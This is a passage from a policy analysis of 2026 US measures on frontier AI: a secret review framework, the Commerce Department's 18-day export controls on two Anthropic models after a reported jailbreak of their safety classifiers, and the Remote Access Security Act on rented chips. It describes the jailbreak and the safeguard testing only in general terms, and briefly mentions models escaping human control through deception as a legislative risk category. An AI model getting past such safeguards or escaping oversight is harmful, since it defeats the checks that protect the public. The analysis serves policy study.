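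OpenAI's safety overview for Astra refers to the company's own threshold and does not mention a federal designation. The NSA may have tested the model and designated it in secret. Or OpenAI may have acted only on its own policy, in which case the federal framework added little to what a cautious developer would have done anyway. The public evidence is not enough to tell which happened.

### Early warning or a licence in disguise

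The main argument for the order is that defenders can use a model that finds flaws to repair their systems before criminals get a similar one. The government also learns about upcoming models without having to approve every release. A voluntary system is quick to set up and easy to change. The 2024 proposals needed public comments and a final rule, and never got past the comment stage.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the order, agrees that a president may need to act against a dangerous model. But Conner, who wrote its article, objects to a president doing so without a law from Congress, published criteria or a way to appeal in court. He imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but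 the order does not rule it out, because its only guidance on choosing partners is that early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure.

Critics on the right make a similar complaint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the program a de facto involuntary system of preapproval. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. The article also reports industry concern that companies that were not briefed may not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

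Secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. A start-up that cannot read the rules cannot design its model or security to meet them, while its larger competitors have at least heard the rules read aloud. The need to classify the benchmark does not justify keeping the framework secret, because officials could withhold the test questions and still publish who may apply to be a trusted partner, the criteria and how to challenge a refusal.

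The administration has instead made less information public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers are supposed to be free to refuse the government, but they also sell to it, which puts them under pressure to agree. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 to federal agencies, and the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to relax limits on military uses of its models. Conner argues that OpenAI must have noticed this, and the export controls on Anthropic, when the government asked it to hold back GPT-5.6. The timing is consistent with that argument, but it does not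 prove that OpenAI acted out of fear. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

Anthropic has proposed giving the government a mandatory power, with much tighter limits. Its draft bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge. Officials might struggle to prove such a serious risk in time, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in making models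 hard to stop, but companies would at least know what the government had to prove.

Congress had not passed any such law by late November 2026. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed another voluntary agreement, under which the companies will monitor their models and have an external auditor check the controls (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Unlike the classified test, the agreement covers biological and chemical risks as well as cyberattacks, but it creates no new legal duties.

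## The June 2026 order to stop foreign access to two Anthropic models

The executive order of June 2 left the government's export powers intact, and on June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them to require Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner, anywhere in the world, could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

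The controls lasted 18 days. In that time Lutnick sent Anthropic three letters, each with different rules about who could use the models.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model that, without safeguards, finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. The general public could use Fable 5, which has many more safeguards.

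Much of the difference comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like harmful hacking. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to also block many requests that are probably harmless. This creates a safety margin, because someone who gets past the classifiers will often reach only harmless material. The drawback is that the model refuses some legitimate requests from ordinary programmers.

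A jailbreak is a way around such safeguards, and it can be narrow, unlocking one behaviour, or universal, unlocking a whole class of them. Anthropic had warned at the launch that narrow jailbreaks affect every developer's models and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

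### The letter of June 12

The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the findings, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Amazon also supplies Anthropic with computing power, but its researchers found the weakness in the safeguards by questioning the finished model.

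According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said the government first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Rozenshtein relates a similar account from Trump's former adviser David Sacks, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

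Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes a copy of the letter that Bloomberg obtained. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model to any destination abroad, or to release it to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

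News agencies that saw the letter describe its reasons differently. The Straits Times reports that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. In Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Reuters reports that he cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Both accounts can be true, because one of the regulations Lutnick relied on requires such a risk, so he had to cite one, but he apparently did not explain why these models posed it. The official who spoke to Axios gave a more practical reason, that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

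### How a rule about foreigners became a shutdown

Americans in the United States did not need a licence to use Fable 5, but Anthropic cut them off too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

The rule on deemed exports made compliance much harder than under an ordinary ban on foreign sales. If Lutnick had restricted only use from abroad, Anthropic could have tried to block foreign internet addresses, although a virtual private network (VPN) can disguise a user's location. But a deemed export takes place inside the United States, and a Canadian engineer in San Francisco may share an internet address with the American at the next desk. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people registered with little more than an email address and the form did not ask their nationality.

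Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export law's definition of a foreign person excludes US citizens and lawful permanent residents but includes companies incorporated abroad. A French engineer with a green card could therefore have used Fable 5, but a French colleague on a temporary visa could not. The order probably also barred an American visiting Paris from using the model, because it applied to every foreign destination.

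Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. In 2024, BIS assumed that an identity check would take 20 minutes. At that rate, checking 100 million people would take about 33 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 17,000 staff. Automated checks of identity documents would be far quicker, but a company could hardly introduce them worldwide in an evening.

Much of the traffic also came from software. A business can build Fable 5 into a sales tool or programming environment that sends it requests automatically, and Anthropic may see only the business's account. In a guide on Mondaq, a law firm warned companies that their foreign employees and contractors might be using the model indirectly, especially through products that switched automatically to the newest version. The firm advised them to find every such connection and block or reroute it. To keep the models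 running for Americans, Anthropic would have had to rely on each business customer to do this correctly and to know the immigration status of everyone using that customer's products.

Even perfect identity checks would have left foreigners an indirect way to use the model. R Street notes that nothing in the order stopped an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer to a foreigner.

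Reddie suggests that Anthropic may also have had a political motive for shutting the models down completely, but the practical difficulties are enough to explain the decision. The officials may not have minded the result, since they had wanted a pause from the start. Export law gave them no obvious way to take a product away from Americans in the United States, but the order to stop foreign access had that effect because Anthropic could not block foreigners alone. It is unclear whether Lutnick expected this.

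### From nationality to a list

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and intensive talks followed. On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Under the terms quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees.

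More than 100 companies and institutions had access, including many Fortune 500 companies, according to a source cited in Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, in an announcement reproduced in Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers*.

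Under the June 12 letter, a German engineer on a temporary visa at an American power company could not use Mythos 5, whatever her job. Under the June 26 letter, she could use it if her employer was on the list. The second rule is much easier to follow because Anthropic only has to check about a hundred organisations, which do not have to sort their staff by nationality.

Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick wrote that his other requirements would "remain in effect until further notice", according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, although the reported weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards. This sequence makes more sense as a decision about users than as one about the models alone, because officials can choose a hundred organisations but cannot vet the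 general public.

The exemption was also easy to withdraw. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A power company that had built its security work around Mythos 5 could lose access without doing anything wrong. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was facing similar limits on GPT-5.6, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

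Companies from friendly countries were not guaranteed a place among the trusted partners either. Semafor reports that American officials had worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A test based only on the location of a company's headquarters would have classed that one as belonging to an allied country.

### From a list to promises

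Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the commitments he listed in return:

- Anthropic would look for security risks in the models and address them.
- It would work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models.
- It would tell the government about malicious activity.

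The Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, DW reports.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the Commerce Department needed to act so drastically.

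Anthropic published a longer set of commitments the same day. Government evaluators would get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, with help from Anthropic's staff. The company would also report significant jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing power for government research and work towards a common industry standard. Anthropic presented some of this as a continuation of earlier work, but it had just lost its best products for 18 days and could lose them again, so it was not in a strong position to refuse a request for cooperation.

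| | June 12 | June 26 | June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 only | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Decision | Licence required | Exemption from the licence | Licence requirement withdrawn |
| The model's features | Cyber capabilities and a reported weakness in safeguards | Safeguards that Lutnick considered appropriate for trusted partners | A repaired weakness and promises about future risks |
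| The users' identity | Foreign persons anywhere, and anyone abroad | Membership of a list | No legal restriction |

The model's features prompted the June 12 letter, but nationality determined who needed a licence. The terms of the June 26 letter depended on who was on the list. The June 30 letter was based mostly on Anthropic's conduct, and its legal terms no longer distinguished between users.

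In practice, the list remained. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, but AP's *Trump Administration Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Models* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was still only available to American organisations the government had vetted. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to add more Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. Those partners no longer needed a licence but still had to wait for access.

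### The case for acting first

The best argument for the order is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. If Fable 5's safeguards failed badly, the public would have abilities that Anthropic thought safe only for selected defenders. Officials had just received a report of a jailbreak and could not be sure whether it was an isolated flaw or a sign of a larger one. They could restore access within days, but nobody could take back stolen files or attack code once criminals had them.

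An "is informed" letter suits such an emergency because it takes effect without public consultation. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes the view that a broad suspension was the cautious choice because officials could stop the exports first and settle the technical dispute later. Even a short delay would help if agencies used it to repair their own systems.

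The strength of this argument depends on what the jailbreak let an attacker do. Sacks described it as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic tested other models and found that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those flaws. If these results are right, an attacker without access to Fable 5 could still use other models to get everything Amazon's researchers got from it.

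*Who pulls the plug*, a comment by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a tension between this defence and Anthropic's description of the model as uniquely dangerous. Both claims can be true, because the model's full abilities may be exceptional while those the jailbreak exposed were ordinary. But Anthropic tested only what was in the report, so it could not rule out a worse, undiscovered jailbreak, which would have worried a cautious official.

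That worry existed before the Amazon report, however, and the government had approved the release anyway, according to Reuters' source. The report justified reviewing the safeguards again, but it would have justified a worldwide shutdown only if it showed that the safeguards were much weaker than earlier tests had suggested. The government has not published evidence of that.

### Missing reasons and excluded allies

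Anthropic's main objection was that if one narrow jailbreak is enough to withdraw a model, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones, because none of them can prevent every jailbreak. The government could answer that it would apply such a strict standard only to models with exceptional hacking abilities. It did not say this publicly, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

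The silence also made it harder to dismiss suspicions of favouritism. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and said it vindicated the Pentagon's decision to stop working with the company. His comment does not prove that Lutnick acted for the same reason. Cato Institute (2026) considered the shortage of known facts itself a rule-of-law concern and called on Congress to pass a framework for AI.

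Some criteria would not be hard to write. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scoring system for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would ask four things about a jailbreak:

1. How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
2. How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How easily can someone turn it into a working attack?
4. How easily can someone obtain it?

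Based on Anthropic's evidence, the one in the Amazon report would score very low on the first question. A shared scale could have helped officials choose a response between ignoring the report and shutting down both models, such as setting a deadline for a better classifier. Developers have an interest in low scores, so the government would need its own testers to apply the scale.

The shutdown also cut off people who were using the models for defence. By June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Leaders from Nvidia and Adobe were among those asking the government to lift the restrictions.

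Allied governments had even less influence over the decision. In early June, after weeks of negotiations, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos. The EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Semafor reports that European officials and other allies told Washington or the press they were frustrated at depending on American decisions. At the G7 summit in France that month, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced models.

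Chatham House objects that cutting off allied defenders and AI safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation governments would need in a shared crisis. The objection is strong because the order was justified by the risk of cyberattacks, and many of the systems that need repair are outside the United States. A trusted-partner scheme among allies would help protect some of those systems, but Chatham House expects it to increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without.

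### Is using a model over the internet an export?

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, they receive an answer, but the model's weights stay on servers in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as extending laws on technology transfers to the mere use of a model.

Rozenshtein considers three things the government might call the export: the weights, the model's answers, or access to the running model. The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. It might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

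The models' answers are more likely to be covered by the statute, which defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. If Fable 5 explained to a foreigner how to build controlled hacking software, that explanation might count as technology. But Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers, and did not identify any controlled items the answers would help to build. The order also stopped Fable 5 from producing recipes and translations for foreigners, which plainly would not qualify.

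The remaining ground for the order is access, and BIS's own statements weigh against it. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2016 BIS rule explains that "potential access" to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. BIS's abandoned 2025 rule on model weights did not restrict remote use either.

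The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a competitor trains a new model on another model's answers and gains some of the original's ability without copying its weights. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this.

Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which is mostly unreadable to them. With enough effort, an expert can work backwards from object code to source code, but the rule on deemed exports excludes object code, so the possibility of extracting technology from it does not count as a release. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make every conversation with Fable 5 a release. The comparison is less convincing for a laboratory that is actually distilling a model on a large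 scale, but an order against that laboratory would not need to cover a Canadian lawyer asking about contracts.

The order's worldwide scope raises a separate problem. According to Just Security, BIS ordinarily uses "is informed" letters for transactions with particular companies, such as chip sales to China. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited allows such a letter when there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use involving certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give that concern a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreigner regardless of country.

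The letter did not require Anthropic to get a licence to serve Americans at home, and a Chinese intelligence officer can pose online as an American as well as a Canadian. The risk of impersonation is therefore a weak argument for including Canadians in the order.

Lutnick's other legal basis lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This fits a new and powerful AI model better, but still leaves open whether using the model over the internet amounts to exporting it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead define the technical features of concern and list such models publicly in 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items. Other developers would then know which models were covered, even if the question about internet access remained.

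Anthropic might also have had a defence, because export law exempts software that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review considers this argument plausible. The defence would be stronger for Fable 5, which had been open to the public for three days, than for Mythos 5.

On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether publicly available models had the same capability, what evidence the department had, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and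 that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. It asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority, but it dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). An order this short is hard to challenge because it can end before a judge rules on it. The House had already passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many members doubted the existing law covered it.

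## The Remote Access Security Act: whether renting computing power can be controlled

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS require licences for using controlled items over a network. Its supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot legally buy. The gap that allows this rental goes back to advice BIS gave in 2009, thirteen years before the chip controls began.

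### A letter from 2009

In October 2008, a company asked BIS whether export rules applied to cloud computing and to grid computing, which spreads a job over many separate machines. BIS (2009) replied that selling computing capacity was outside the rules, because the provider did not ship or transmit goods, software or technology to the user. For the same reason, the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

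The letter had limits. A provider that sent controlled software or unpublished technical manuals to a customer could still be exporting them. Americans still needed a licence to sell computing time if they knew it would directly help someone build chemical or biological weapons, or missiles in certain countries.

Conditions attached to exported hardware also continued to apply. Under one licence exception, nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, could not use certain exported computers, even remotely. BIS confirmed that this restriction applied even when the owner rented the computers out. It exempted cloud systems that moved jobs among so many machines that nobody could tell which one a customer was using. That exemption would probably not cover a large training run today, because the customer reserves thousands of specific chips for months.

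BIS extended the advice twice. In 2011, it told cloud providers that they did not need deemed-export licences for foreign technicians who could see customers' controlled data, according to *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that using a program in the cloud without downloading it is not an export of software, although technology might still be transferred. Latham & Watkins credits the 2014 opinion with letting the online software industry grow quickly. The firm also stresses that all three opinions answer particular questions and that BIS never intended them as a complete set of rules.

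After the chip controls of 2022, a Chinese company could rent advanced chips either in a third country or in the United States. Tan explains that BIS had some control over rentals in third countries, because it could attach conditions to the chips' export licences. It had far less power over rentals in the United States. When an American cloud company buys chips for a data center in Virginia, nothing leaves the country, so there is no export licence to attach conditions to.

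### What the House passed

The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025 as H.R. 2683, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026.

The bill would add remote access to the activities that the government can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American statute on dual-use exports. In the text printed in Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the definition has four parts:

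1. The item is under American export jurisdiction.
2. The user is a foreign person.
3. The user reaches the item through a network, from somewhere other than where the item is.
4. The Secretary of Commerce determines that its use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

The first three parts exclude very little. American jurisdiction covers everything in the United States, American-made items anywhere and some foreign products made with American parts or technology, unless the regulations exempt them. A foreign person can be from an allied country such as Canada and does not have to be abroad, so a foreign student in Boston who logs in to a chip in Virginia would qualify. The bill's scope therefore depends almost entirely on the Secretary's judgement of risk, and the bill gives no examples to guide that judgement. The bill does not mention AI models, training compute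 or any dangerous capability.

The 2024 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* listed training an AI model that could make weapons of mass destruction much easier to obtain, automate cyberattacks on many kinds of target, or help automated systems escape human control through deception. It also listed hacking tools and quantum computers that could help with cyberattacks.

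Some speeches in the House in January 2026 misdescribed the bill being voted on. Representative Baumgartner, a cosponsor, said that remote access meant access by people "of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, and gave examples involving dangerous AI models and spyware. Those limits and examples are in the Senate bill, not the House bill. Representative Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said the bill "demands that the administration act", but the text only allows it to. BIS would decide which items, users and purposes required a licence. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules, but wouldn't need their approval.

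### The narrower Senate bill

The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), S. 3519, is a companion bill from two Republicans and two Democrats. It gives BIS much less discretion than the House bill does.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
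| Where the user is | Anywhere away from the item | Outside the United States and away from the item |
| Risk test | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| Examples of serious risk | None | Dangerous AI models, offensive hacking and abusive surveillance |
| Expiry | None | After ten years |

The Senate bill treats a company as Chinese if it is located or headquartered in China, or if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. It therefore covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company but not an independent Singaporean company.

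The Senate's examples of dangerous models closely follow the 2024 list, except that finding software flaws to report or repair them does not count. The words "such as" introduce the examples, so the Secretary could also rely on a risk not among them.

The word "demonstrated" could be read strictly to mean that BIS has to wait until somebody trains a dangerous model on rented chips, by which time the developer may have copied the weights. But the bill refers to the use of the item, not to what a particular customer has done, so the Secretary could argue that American models trained on similar chips, such as Claude Mythos Preview, have already demonstrated the risk. That reading seems more sensible, though a Chinese company that lost its contract would dispute it.

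### Which services to cover

The Senate bill covers only infrastructure as a service, in which the customer rents bare machines. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises this as too narrow. A developer that trains a model on rented machines would be covered, but it could avoid the bill by using platform as a service, in which the provider runs the machines and the customer supplies the data and training instructions. The bill also leaves out software as a service, which gives the customer a finished product such as a chatbot.

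IAPS compares the options on two scales, one for the items and one for the services. The two bills and its own proposal fall on them as follows:

| | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Advanced AI chips only | Everything on the Commerce Control List (Senate bill, IAPS) | Everything subject to export rules (House bill) |
| Services | Infrastructure (Senate bill) | Infrastructure and platforms (IAPS) | Infrastructure, platforms and software (House bill) |

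The Commerce Control List is BIS's list of items with specific technical controls. The House bill would also cover items that are subject to export rules but not on the list, including much ordinary software.

The IAPS proposal closes a loophole that would let a cloud provider escape the law by managing the machines for its customer. But its suggested wording covers services that let a customer "operate" an AI model as well as train one. That would include hosting a downloaded model for a small business, and it is hard to distinguish hosting a model from providing a finished chatbot.

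Including software would give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models, which Lutnick may have lacked when he restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. IAPS does not think this is a reason to leave software out, because it would rather have Congress specify what BIS may control than have officials rely on broad readings of laws written for other purposes. That is a good argument for a carefully limited clause on software, but the House bill has no such limits. A future Secretary could use it to repeat the June order, which also applied to Canadians, with clearer legal authority.

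*America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress*, a 2026 opinion column in Blaze Media, accepts that the gap for rented chips is real but considers the House bill too broad. It proposes making licensing stricter the more lasting frontier capability a transaction gives the customer. Under this approach, a huge training run would receive far more scrutiny than questions sent to a monitored chatbot.

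### How much Chinese companies rent

The simplest argument for restricting rentals is consistency. Representative Huizenga said in the House debate, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." A rented chip performs the same computations as a purchased one. Tan considers rented chips more than sufficient for training frontier models or analysing intelligence, though less so for weapons that need a chip on board.

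Tan also lists the best-known cases. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center for financial and scientific AI. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 Blackwell B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries.

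Tencent's contract could support training a very large model, while INF Tech's is better suited to adapting existing ones. If each chip sustains 4.7 × 10^14 operations a second, the speed measured on the similar B300 in the training run described earlier, a run of 10^26 operations would take Tencent about five and a half months and INF Tech almost three years. Better-tuned software could roughly halve both times.

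IAPS estimates that rented chips could raise China's total access to advanced computing by about 60% in 2026. The estimate assumes rentals equivalent to 670,000 H100s, which implies that China would otherwise have about 1.1 million. If the figure is even roughly right, renting is a major source of computing power for China. But the estimate relies on reports about a market in which neither side has to disclose its contracts, so it deserves less confidence than the individual deals.

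Nearly all of this evidence concerns American chips in other countries. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent in the United States too, but finds much less information about it. The best-documented case of a Chinese organisation using an American provider is still Shenzhen University's use of Amazon's cloud, and Issues in Science and Technology notes that it came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. There may be few known cases because such rentals are rare, or because nobody is required to look for them.

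The known customers also provide little evidence of military use. INF Tech's stated purposes were commercial, and an organisation's link to the state does not show what it did with a chip. Commercial models do help armies too, as supporters of restriction can reply, but that is an argument about future use, which these rental contracts do not prove.

### What a restriction might cost

CSET's 2024 objections, including lost customers and lost information, are still central to the debate. Tan adds that BIS already struggles to enforce its hardware controls, so cloud companies would have to do most of the work of checking users. Foreign data centers might buy Chinese chips to avoid these checks. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) warns that the act could disrupt compliance systems that cloud companies have built over nearly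 twenty years on the assumption that computing power is not an export.

Customers are less likely to switch to Chinese suppliers in the short run because, according to Tan, those suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips to sell abroad. The risk grows over the five to seven years that many of these rental contracts last. Nobody has measured how many customers would leave.

China has recently retaliated against export controls. In 2025, the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries mostly owned by restricted Chinese companies, and China responded with sweeping limits on rare earth exports, although American tariffs were also a cause. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, including those needed for American weapons, so it could restrict exports again.

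The objection that the United States would lose visibility into Chinese companies' use of rented computing power is more complicated. American law lets intelligence agencies collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, but Tan suspects that Chinese companies know this and prefer data centers in third countries for that reason. If so, the United States would lose little information by cutting off rentals in third countries, which it can barely see, and more by cutting off rentals at home. It is almost impossible for outsiders to judge this argument because the usefulness of the information is secret.

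Some opponents would rather save the restriction for an emergency. Tan says the government could use it effectively only once, because China would respond by speeding up its own chip production. This is a reason to delay a ban, but it does not show that Congress should withhold the power to impose one. Tan also suggests that the bill could strengthen the American negotiating position even if BIS never used it. If BIS did act, he would have it start with organisations on the Entity List and reserve licence reviews for clusters large enough to train frontier models.

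### BIS acts without the bill

The bill's sponsors believed BIS needed it. In December 2025, Senator McCormick argued that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model on advanced chips remotely (Senator Dave McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). BIS had itself urged Congress to pass the bill (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), apparently because it thought the law had to change first.

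In November 2026, BIS still issued a rule requiring licences for chips at foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country. A BIS (2026) press release describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

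BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The rule formally covers chips, which BIS can plainly regulate, and a licence depends on what the data center will do with them. BIS had already used this approach for some chip sales to China in January 2026, when a rule in the Federal Register (2026) required recipients to check their customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

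For chips already abroad, BIS relies on the idea of a transfer within one country. Suppose a data center in Malaysia imports chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer. The chips never move, but BIS treats the change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer that needs a licence.

WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. The rule appears to regulate a service that foreign companies provide, and BIS had long treated such services as outside its rules. It also requires data centers with large Chinese customers to get a licence within 90 days to continue, but doesn't identify the prohibition the licence would lift.

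BIS also now reads its October 2023 rule on chips sent abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China as covering, for example, chips for a data center where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half the computing power. National Law Review notes that this would make some rentals since 2023 illegal, though many companies thought they were allowed. As recently as May 2026, Tan described such arrangements as perfectly legal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deals "significant but contestable".

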